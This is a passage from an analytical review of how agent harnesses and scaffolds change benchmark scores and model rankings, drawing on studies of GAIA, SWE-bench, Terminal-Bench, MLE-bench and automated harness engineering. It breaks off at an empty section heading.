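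Repeating the runs doesn't remove this error, because both runs used the same tasks. The repeats were also oddly alike, differing by at most one point in each of the nine cells of Zhang and colleagues' grid. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated identical runs on all 500 tasks, the scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. With 100 tasks, similar systems would have standard deviations of about 1.6 to 4 points. This comparison is rough because the models and harnesses were different, but nine pairs of runs that close would be surprising even at the low end of the range.

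Small differences between models take many more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation that detecting a 2-point gain on the full 500 tasks takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36.

This matters most for the ranking reversals. A reversal happens when two models swap places between two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues count six in nine comparisons, which is the most that three models and three harnesses allow. If two models swap places between H₁ and H₂ and swap back between H₂ and H₃, they have the same order in H₁ and H₃, so each of the three pairs of models can produce at most two reversals.

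Getting all six possible reversals is weak evidence that the best model depends on the harness, because it would happen 47% of the time if the order of the models in each harness were completely random. Two of the six would also have disappeared if GPT-5.4 had solved one more task in H₂, where it tied with Kimi K2.6 at 59 in one run and solved one fewer task than Kimi in the other.

Some of the interaction may well be real. GLM-5.1 gained 9 points from H₂ to H₃, while Kimi K2.6 gained only 1.5. In Zhang and colleagues' logs, H₃'s checks often caught a fix that would have broken something else. This may be how H₃ helps, and if so, a model that makes more of these mistakes should benefit more. A larger sample of tasks could settle whether GLM-5.1 makes more of them than Kimi K2.6.

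### Ranking models and ranking systems

A larger sample would help much less in determining which model is best in general. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. The data cover 54 models and 13 harnesses, though most combinations are missing. They estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks what it compares, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise).

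Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems and between 0.15 and 0.84 for models. Both ranges come from the same attempts, but the interaction between a model and the rest of its system counts as signal when measuring systems and as noise when measuring models. If Kimi K2.6 happens to work unusually well in H₂, a customer who buys that combination benefits, but the good fit makes the test a less reliable guide to how Kimi ranks among models in general.

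More tasks don't remove that accident. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking approaches

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MH / n_H)

where σ²_M is the variance from lasting differences between models, σ²_MH is the variance from interaction and n_H is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, an endless benchmark with one harness can't get past 0.5, while one with four harnesses can reach 0.8. In Hardy and colleagues' data, unlimited tasks would add at most about 0.10 to the reliability of any benchmark's model ranking. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, they would raise it from 0.148 to 0.153.

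The values are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the models at 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. They also count one network at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Reasoning effort is part of the system, so some of the variance they attribute to models comes from the system, and their reliability figures may not apply to rankings of the networks themselves.

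### Disclosing the harness

Few organisations will run a full grid for every new model. Zhang and colleagues' more modest proposal is a harness card, which developers would publish with each benchmark score. It has seven parts, shown here with the main entries for H₃:

| Part | What the developer discloses | H₃ in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, and its limits | Sealed container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
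| Tools | Which tools the model has, and how it learns of errors | Tools relevant to the task, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | How the harness selects and compresses the model's input | 32,000-token cap, summaries of old steps, retrieval of five past steps |
| Scheduling | When the system retries, stops or hands over | Three attempts, return to one of the last three saved states |
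| Observability | What records the run leaves | Full logs, ten saved states |
| Verification | Which checks the harness applies | Self-checks, full output validation, anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permissions and points of human approval | Mainly a list of permitted tools |

Two cards side by side would show that one system had a verifier and the other didn't, but not how many points the verifier was worth. For that, Zhang and colleagues recommend a grid of at least two models and two harnesses, along with a count of reversals and partial eta-squared. This statistic divides the interaction by the sum of the interaction and the error between repeated runs. It comes to about 0.92 for their own grid, which is less decisive than it looks because the repeated runs differed very little and the error leaves out the luck of which tasks were in the sample. Zhang and colleagues do warn that the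 statistic tends to be too high in small grids.

Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed harness as a valid way to compare models, but they dispute the objection that a shared standard harness would make disclosure unnecessary. They argue that any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others, and that fixing the harness hides the gains available from improving it. They also doubt that companies competing on their harnesses would all adopt one. Their strongest point is the one about design choices. Hardy and colleagues' formula supports it, because with only one harness, no number of tasks can show whether a model scores well because it is good or because it suits that harness. A standard harness is still enough for anyone who plans to use that harness.

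Another objection is that model and harness can't be separated at all, because users only ever get the combination. Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes deployment, but argue that anyone who presents a score as a ranking of models has already claimed to separate the two, and should give readers the information needed to check that claim. That seems right, but a grid can isolate only the model's average over the harnesses in it, and a different set of harnesses could give a different average. This hardly matters when the interaction between model and harness is small, but when it is large, as it may be for a model trained inside one harness, the average may not match the model's score with any actual harness.

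The practical obstacle is commercial because, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, describing a harness exposes design choices that a vendor may regard as trade secrets. The paper suggests partial disclosure in a fixed format, based on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that a US executive order helped to establish. It predicts that pressure to disclose will come from leaderboards that refuse entries without a harness description and from large buyers that require one before buying.

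## How much difference does the system make in practice?

In experiments that keep the model fixed and change the harness, results range from no detectable difference to a gap of 74 percentage points. Some of the large differences come from faults and mismatched tools, and some of the small ones come from comparing harnesses that barely differ.

### A 28-point gap on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each combination of model and harness attempted every question three times, and Starace published the predictions before collecting the data.

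The first harness was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that could send an answer back. The third made the model write a full plan without tools and then carry it out in a fresh prompt. The same model played every role.

On the 86 harder questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. It trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (69%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (76%) when all three models used ReAct, but led them when all three used the planner, actor and rater, with Gemini at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 78%.

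The gap is less certain than it looks, partly because of a software fault. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own software library could not read, which spoiled 314 runs, all with Claude models and none with ReAct. The 28-point figure leaves these runs out. Counting them as wrong cuts the gap to 14 points and puts Opus back in last place among the three.

Counting the runs that hit the fault as wrong is too harsh, since many would have succeeded without it. But leaving them out is probably too generous, because the fault occurred when the software had trimmed earlier steps from the model's input. That happens in long runs, which hard questions tend to produce. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28.

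ReAct also had different tools. It had a web browser, while the two structured harnesses had the same two tools, a search tool and a text editor, so the gap reflects differences in both the tools and the loop. Opus's scores in the two structured harnesses were only 1.3 points apart.

The same comparison produced larger gaps for two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, scored 51% with the three roles and 25% with the plan written first. Gemini did better with the plan, scoring 86% against 75% with the three roles. Gemini's 11-point gap is the cleanest evidence in the experiment that the structure of a harness matters, because the tools were the same and the fault did not affect Gemini's runs.

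Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points with Haiku to 13 with Sonnet 4.6 and 3 with Opus. But on the harder questions, the gaps for the same models were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace concluded that the gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve.

But between the two harnesses with the same tools, the gaps on the harder questions are 26, 3.5 and 1.3 points. This matches the prediction, at least among the Claude models. The prediction may have failed in the wider comparison because of ReAct's browser rather than because strong models need more structure.

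Starace had also planned to let the models reason at length before acting, but switched this off to control costs. A model that cannot think first may gain more than usual from a harness that makes it plan, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against 9 and 6 for the structured harnesses, so heavier tool use doesn't explain the gaps.

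### Commercial harnesses against simple ones

Companies put a great deal of engineering into coding harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026, METR tested whether these harnesses achieve a longer time horizon than a simple loop. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

METR normally uses one of two scaffolds, ReAct or its own Triframe, in which the model proposes several actions at each step and rates them before one is carried out. It compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. To account for chance in the sample of tasks, it randomly resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%.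 Neither difference was statistically significant.

The reason may be that Claude Code and Codex are designed for a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user. A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to be the reason, because Claude Code's time horizon barely changed when METR raised its budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million.

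The comparison slightly favours METR's harnesses, because each model ran in whichever of METR's two harnesses suited it better, according to preliminary results. METR also described its connections to the commercial products as rough, and it did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained for Codex. It doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller improvement could matter a lot.

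Finding no significant difference does not show that the difference is small. To address this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three coding harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), then repeated many of the runs unchanged. They also looked separately at the 45 tasks that would take a person at least an hour.

On those 45 tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as switching to another harness. Switching to another model changed 26%. On 445 easier tasks, which only four of the models attempted, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points at 90% confidence.

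The exceptions depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set, probably because OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but its scores in the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

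Costs varied much more than scores. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest and brought no detectable gain. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a similar pattern with two models. Changing the harness moved the success rate by at most 8 points but changed the token cost by a factor of 40. Competent coding harnesses probably differ more in price than in success rate.

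### The same harness on different tasks

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, found big effects even with matched tool permissions and budgets. It tested each of four harnesses (OpenCode, Codex, Pi and DeepAgents) with each of four models on six benchmarks, repeating each task four times. The total, including some extra reference systems, was 52,168 runs.

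OpenCode was the best harness overall, but not for every model or task. On the same 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, MiniMax M3 scored 63% in OpenCode and 31% in Codex, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 32% in OpenCode and 36% in Codex. The choice of harness therefore changed which model scored higher.

The published scores can be divided into shares for the model, the harness and their interaction, as with Zhang, Xu and colleagues' three-by-three grid. For the four benchmarks that all four models attempted, the shares of variance are:

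| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (customer service) | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench, 45 hard tasks (software repair) | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench (long inputs and many tools) | 9% | 67% | 23% |

The same models and harnesses can thus support the claim that the model accounts for nearly all of the difference in performance, or the claim that the harness does. On VitaBench, the researchers turned off the harnesses' own tools, so every agent could act only through the benchmark's ordering and booking functions. That removed much of what could have made the harnesses perform differently.

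On LOCA-Bench, agents must track changing information across inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, and choosing what the model reads is a large part of the harness's job. All four models scored highest with Codex. MiniMax scored 87% in Codex and 13% in Pi, a 74-point gap. The experiment compared whole harnesses, so it does not show which part of Codex was responsible.

Some of the large gaps seem to come from a particular model and harness working badly together, rather than from a generally bad harness. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70 out of 100 in OpenCode but only 12 in both Codex and Pi. Codex and Pi worked with the other two models tested, which scored between 53 and 63 in them.

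Kimi also finished almost every run normally and submitted something the benchmark could grade. In 40% of its runs in Pi, its reasoning included a planned action that it never requested, but those runs scored about as badly as the rest, so the low scores remain unexplained. An evaluator who tested Kimi only in Codex would have concluded that it couldn't do office work.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) contains similar reversals. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks and, on some of these, compared a harness built for that benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code, and 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench.

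Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% on CORE-Bench Hard in the specialised harness and 35.6% in the general one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set to high reasoning effort, did better in the general harness, scoring 37.8% compared with 24.4% in the specialised one. The gaps are seven and six papers out of 45, and most of the leaderboard's results come from single runs, so neither gap is strong evidence on its own.

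A few of the leaderboard's results also seem to reflect malfunctions more than capability. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% in a research harness, while its successor, Opus 4.1, scored 28.5% in the same harness. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent can fail silently when it hits a provider's usage limit, and the benchmark then marks the answer wrong. They also threw out all the results from one customer-service harness after finding that its prompt contained examples from the test.

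The interaction between harness and model can be just as strong when AI agents write the harness. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), GLM 5.3 scored 0.435 in a harness built by GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.094 in one built by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The order reversed with MiniMax M3, which scored 0.072 in the GPT harness and 0.366 in the DeepSeek one. Each score averages only five runs, and two of the GLM runs in the DeepSeek harness failed because of a defect in how it handled cut-off tool calls.

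### Why the results disagree

The gap between the best and worst harness depends heavily on how bad the worst one is. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The effect is real, but it is very weak evidence of how much a competent team would gain by replacing a working harness with a better one.

The two experiments on the same 45 SWE-bench tasks show how much the choice of harness matters. In the Shanghai experiment, Kimi's best and worst scores across harnesses were 38 points apart, and MiniMax's were 32 apart. With only OpenCode and Pi, the two strongest harnesses on those tasks, the gaps fall to 7 and 11 points. Both large drops came in Codex and DeepAgents, neither of which comes from the company that made the model.

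The two experiments agree closely where they overlap. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode solved 11 of the 45 tasks in each of Liu and Han's two runs and an average of 10 in the Shanghai experiment.

The gap between best and worst also grows with the number of harnesses, even when they are all equally good. If one unchanged system is run five times and its scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest will differ by 2.3 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two runs. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models in five harnesses on business software tasks and found a median gap of 8.6 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points if the standard deviation were 1.8 points, the highest that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 coding tasks.

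Whether to include the worst harness depends on what the comparison is for. A safety evaluator who has tried one harness needs to know how much capability a poor choice could hide, and the large gaps show that it could be a lot. A company that already has a good harness wants to know how much a better one would add, which for coding seems to be a few points at most with many models.

How much the models differ in ability matters just as much. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific fields, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown compounds. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, and the harness for 1.5%. The paper concludes that harness engineering alone cannot fix the agents' poor scientific reasoning.

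The 1.5% is unsurprising, because there were only two harnesses and they were very similar. Both used the same tools and the same basic loop, but one had the model write its tool requests in the same text as its reasoning, while the other had it make them in a structured format. By contrast, the three models included GPT-4o, from 2024, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Ríos-García and colleagues estimated reasoning ability from separate quiz questions for each model in each field, so some of the 41.4% may reflect differences between fields as well as between models.

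Their stronger evidence comes from another test that gave agents the opening steps of a successful run. One or two steps were enough to help with routine work such as building a machine-learning pipeline. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This suggests that better context has limits, but the test didn't include a harness that checks each hypothesis or makes many attempts.

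As with the three-by-three grid, the shares of variance depend on which models are included. On Starace's harder GAIA questions, excluding faulty runs, the model accounts for about 75% of the variance in scores and the harness for 13%. Without Haiku, which scored far below the other models, the model's share falls to 24% and the harness's rises to 54%.

Harnesses that offer different tools can score differently for reasons unrelated to how well they are designed. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off internet access. If only one harness had offered web access, it would have looked far better at repairing software.

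Budgets are harder to match fairly. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every model call, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. An equal token limit therefore favours the lighter harness, while an equal step limit lets the heavier one use more tokens. Either limit is valid, depending on whether the aim is to compare performance for a given number of tokens or a given number of steps.

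The kind of task may explain much of what remains. A coding agent can search files, edit them and run tests from a command line, which even a very simple harness provides, so a better one may add little. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found something similar on AI research and development tasks, where three models kept the same order in all three harness settings. The harness made the biggest difference on LOCA-Bench, which puts far more weight on managing the model's input.

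The main comparisons are:

| Study | What varied | Effect of the harness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | Five models, three harnesses, GAIA | Up to 28 points within one model, or 23 if faulty runs count as wrong | Baseline had different tools, reasoning was off, and a fault spoiled 314 runs |
| METR | Two models, each in a commercial and a simple harness | No significant difference in time horizon | Only two models, and rough connections to the commercial products |
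| Liu and Han | Seven models, three coding harnesses, with repeated runs | Mostly within 5 points on the larger task set, with exceptions of 8 to 14 points | Mostly software repair, and too few hard tasks to detect small effects |
| *When Agents Fail* | Four models, four harnesses, six benchmarks | From a few points to 74, with rankings that change by model and task | Many untuned pairings, and no test of separate components |
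| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three models, two harnesses, eight scientific fields | 1.5% of explained variance | Nearly identical harnesses and very unequal models |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Nine models, nine benchmarks, a second harness on some | 15.5 points for Opus 4.1 on CORE-Bench Hard, with reversals for other models | Mostly single runs, and an incomplete grid |

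## Do better models make the surrounding system unnecessary?

Developers often add a part to a harness because the model does something badly. If later models are trained to do it well, the part becomes unnecessary, and the capability moves from the system into the weights. People call this a model absorbing its harness, and it has happened to some parts of coding harnesses. Other parts do work that a network can't do alone, and harder tasks keep creating new uses for them.

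### The shrinking gap on SWE-bench

The argument that better models absorb the work of the surrounding system often starts with SWE-bench Verified. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for the same models in different harnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, ranges from 33.6% to 53.6%, while the later Claude Opus models range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Even the minimal mini-SWE-agent reached 76.8%, so a good enough model seems hardly to need a harness.

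But both ranges mix scores from different models. The 73.2% is from Opus 4, and the higher scores are from its successor, Opus 4.5. The 33.6% is from June 2024, so it must be from the first release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other Sonnet scores are from the October version, at least where Guo and colleagues specify the version. Without the June score, Sonnet's range is 4.6 points, about the same as the Opus range.

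Comparing harnesses on exactly the same model is safer. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with scores from the benchmark's leaderboard, and the table combines its results with Guo and colleagues' figures for Opus 4.5. Scores near the top of the scale have less room to rise, so the brackets show the share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that the larger harness removed.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Shell and editing tools |
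|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 66.4% (29%) | 63.2% (22%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 70.4% (16%) | 72.4% (21%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | – | 73.2% (17%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% (3%) | – |

OpenHands adds less as the models improve. The other harness removes nearly the same share of failures with each model, so most of the fall in its lead, from 10.4 points to 5.6, comes from having fewer failures left to fix. The 3% figure for OpenHands is also uncertain because it depends on the baseline setting. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended reasoning but 74.4% with a medium setting, and OpenHands removes about 12% of failures when compared with the lower score. Anthropic's own harness scored 80.9%, removing 18% of failures even when compared with the higher score.

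Hu and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence for absorption, because they controlled the settings. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in the more elaborate OpenCode on 300 repair tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The strongest DeepSeek model scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. It still failed about two thirds of the tasks in both, so OpenCode can't have stopped helping because too few tasks were left to solve.

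### Models that run their own search

The most direct test of absorption comes from machine-learning engineering. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) used MLE-bench, a set of past data-science competitions in which an agent can earn the medal its result would have won against human entrants. They held the model, hardware and time limit fixed and added the usual parts of a harness one at a time.

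They began with a harness that asked the model for a complete program, ran it, and returned any error message. Then they gave the model a shell and file access, so it could look at the data and run its own code. With strong models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, this change produced by far the largest improvement they measured.

Brilliantov and colleagues next added a search program that chose which earlier solution the model should build on. They tested four rules: continue from the latest solution, improve the best one, balance good solutions against little-explored ones, or start afresh every time. Over 24 hours, no rule did significantly better than another. The largest gap was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6. When they removed the search program and let the model work in one long session, it won medals more often than under any of the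 four rules.

Teams of agents did no better than the single session, which won medals 55.7% of the time on a smaller set of tasks. The rate was 45.2% when the model was encouraged to delegate, 52.4% when three sessions ran side by side, and 33.3% when those sessions could also message each other.

With GLM 5.2, the single session also won medals in more competitions (62.5%) than the best of four published harnesses built for this kind of work (47.1%). Judging from the logs, the model seems to have done on its own the search that those harnesses impose. It built one general pipeline, tried changes to it while reusing earlier code and results, and shifted towards combining models near the end.

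Brilliantov and colleagues attribute this to training on agent tasks, and two results support them. The final DeepSeek V4 models gained more from the shell than the preview versions did. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, a published search harness still scored higher on average, though the difference could be chance. The comparison may favour their own design, which they knew best, even though they fixed bugs in the others. Some of the intervals are also too wide to rule out modest gains.

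### Harder tasks reverse the pattern

On other tasks, the stronger models are the ones that gain from a larger harness. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch, running a finished copy to work out what the program should do. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models that Hu and colleagues tested did consistently better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On all 200 tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7%. It also raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had gained almost nothing on software repair, from 45.1% to 52.5%.

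The agents' logs show that the harness helped partly by changing how the model explored a finished program before rebuilding it. When Qwen3.7-Max was asked to rebuild a tool called jq in mini-SWE-agent, it ran the finished copy 133 times without covering the main functions, and passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, which Hu and colleagues built by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent, it ran the copy 43 times and passed 68%. With a calendar program, the model made the opposite mistake in mini-SWE-agent, running the finished copy only three times before it started writing, and passed 62% of the tests. In NanoHarness it ran the copy 45 times and passed 75%.

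Both sets of results would fit a simple pattern in which weak models can't use a complicated harness, stronger ones can, and the strongest can do the task without it. The gain from a harness would then rise and later fall as models improve, and it would peak later on harder tasks. The DeepSeek models fit this pattern on software repair, where OpenCode added little to the early R1, more to V3 and V3.1, and 0.6 points to V4-Pro. The pattern would also explain why METR found no significant benefit from commercial coding harnesses while strong models still showed large gaps on GAIA. If it holds, the gains on ProgramBench should fade too. However, Hu and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, and with it on, the gains might already have peaked.

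On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score gaps between harnesses running the same model show no sign of narrowing as models improve. Guo and colleagues found a 16-point range across harnesses for GPT-5, 18 points for the later Claude Opus 4.6 (58.0% to 76.4%) and 21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median range across 20 models was 13.6 points. The scores come from public submissions with different settings, and some developers tuned their harnesses on the benchmark, so the ranges probably overstate what a good harness would add on new tasks.

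### What a search program can do that one answer cannot

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some harnesses to remain useful as models improve. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) compares a model inside a search program with a model that must produce the same answer alone. The example task is to decide whether a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links, contains a route from a starting point s to a target t.

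In the first arrangement, the model does almost nothing. Given the graph and two points, it reports whether a link runs directly from one to the other. The harness does the rest:

1. It keeps a list of the points reached so far, which at first contains only s.
2. It takes a point from the list that it hasn't yet explored, and asks the model whether that point links to each of the others.
3. It adds any newly reached points to the list.
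4. It repeats this until it reaches t, in which case a route exists, or runs out of unexplored points, in which case none does.

For a graph with N points, this takes at most N² very easy calls, or a million for a graph with 1,000 points. The harness only has to store which points it has reached and which it has explored.

Gai and colleagues use three classes of problem from complexity theory to show that a model alone can't match this. The first two concern circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates arranged in layers.

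- AC⁰ contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input grows. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- TC⁰ also allows gates that count, switching on when enough of their inputs are on.
- NL contains the problems that a program can solve with a very small memory, one that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, if it may guess at each step and needs just one series of guesses to succeed.

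Looking up a single link is in AC⁰. Finding a route is in NL, because a program can repeatedly guess the next point and check the link without storing the points it has already visited. An AC⁰ circuit can translate any other NL problem into finding a route, so if TC⁰ circuits could find routes, they could solve everything in NL, which is widely conjectured to be impossible.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Earlier work had shown that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a TC⁰ circuit can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one pass. If the conjecture is right, any transformer will fail on some graphs when it has to decide in one pass whether a route exists, even though it can check any single link.

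A model with a short chain of thought is still limited to TC⁰. If the number of tokens it can write before answering is only proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, there are few enough possible texts that a circuit could check them all in parallel with only two more layers.

This argument fails for longer chains, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A model that can write enough can keep the list of reached points in its own text and do the search there. The logarithm is only about 20 for an input of a million symbols, and frontier models routinely write thousands of tokens. The theorem allows any fixed multiple of the logarithm, so it sets no exact limit for a real model. It also covers all graphs, including ones far larger than anyone would put in a prompt.

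The theorem is therefore weak evidence that frontier models need a search program written by someone else. A model with shell access could also write the search itself in a dozen lines of code. The harness's designer would then have nothing to add, but the system would still need a computer outside the model to run the code.

### Training a model on its harness's records

Gai and colleagues also tried to train the benefit of a harness into a model. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that solves about 31% of their competition mathematics problems in one attempt. Their harness arranges calls to the model in a tree. In the largest version, 64 calls each propose a solution, 16 each combine four of those solutions, four combine the results, and a last call writes the answer. These 85 calls raise accuracy to 43.6%.

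They then trained copies of the model to write out the whole record of a run, ending with the answer, in one pass. The best same-sized copies levelled off near 36%, so training captured roughly 5 of the 13 points. Copies trained on the records of the deepest trees did worse. Adjusting more of the weights during training added only 2.2 points, but a larger student model, with 4 billion weights instead of 1.7 billion, outscored the harness that produced its training records.

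That last result doesn't show how much the larger model learned from the records, because a larger model is usually better at mathematics anyway. Gai and colleagues also appear to have run this comparison with a four-call tree, which is much easier to beat than the 85-call one.

In tests on tiny models trained from scratch, larger models did better, but not always well enough to match the search methods they learned from. The models learned to solve a box-pushing puzzle from the records of two such methods. The largest model overtook one of them. Increasing model size narrowed the gap with the other from 65 points to 13, but no model closed it.

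In another test, on arithmetic problems with 20 steps, longer reasoning completely closed the gap between a model working alone and one in a harness that checked each step. When trained to write only the first few steps before answering, the model did far worse alone than in the harness. Its accuracy alone jumped when it learned to write 19 steps instead of 18, and from then on it matched the harness. Gai and colleagues had switched off Qwen's long-reasoning mode in the mathematics experiment, so the 36% measures what a small model absorbs when it has to answer briefly. Developers don't use frontier models that way on hard problems.

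### Harnesses that an AI improves

If every new model needs a different harness, adapting the harness by hand may take too long to be worthwhile. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this work. The system runs a set of tasks, and one agent reads the logs and explains why tasks failed. Another agent edits the harness and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break. The next round tests those predictions, and the system reverses edits that didn't work. The agents can't change the tests, the model or its reasoning budget, so any gain comes from the harness.

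Lin and colleagues started with a harness that had only a shell, and used GPT-5.4 in every role. After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex scored 71.9%. They then put each new part into the original harness separately:

| Part added | What it contained | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 12 lessons from earlier runs | +5.6 points |
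| Tools | A larger shell tool that displays hints from nearby files | +3.3 |
| Middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) | A forced check before the agent may finish | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | −2.3 |
| All four | | +7.3 |

Each task is worth 1.1 points, so the smaller changes amount to about two tasks. Still, the general advice did not help by itself. The three helpful parts overlap, since their separate gains add up to 11.1 points. Lin and colleagues found that several of them made the agent repeat the same final checks. The editing agent was also poor at predicting which tasks would get worse. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix did improve, five times the rate for random guessing, but only 12% of the tasks it marked as at risk got worse, about twice the rate for random guessing.

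The finished harness raised other models' scores without further changes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 points, Qwen-3.6-Plus 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.1, while GPT-5.4 at two other reasoning settings gained 2.3. But these models attempted the same 89 tasks that had shaped the harness, so the gains could come from tuning to those particular tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which the harness had not been tuned on, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

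Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this suspicion by keeping 34 tasks out of the tuning. Averaged over three models, the tuned harness scored 63.2% on those tasks, the same as the original. However, they ran a lighter version of the method, with five rounds and one attempt per task, and each of the 34 tasks was worth 2.9 points, so they could have missed a modest general gain. In another comparison, without access to the tests, they used the same number of attempts to sample five answers and let the model choose one. This averaged 72.3%, against 67.4% for the tuned harness.

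The same researchers found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. Letting the agent revise its own memory, tools and instructions as it played raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, on a scale that rewards finishing in few moves. Memory accounted for less than half of each gain. Much of the rest came from tools the agents wrote for themselves, such as one for comparing successive images. Here a better model seems to get more out of a harness because it can build one. It can also build one for a weaker model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), automatically built harnesses lifted GPT-5.4-mini above the full GPT-5.4 working without one.

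### What stays outside the weights

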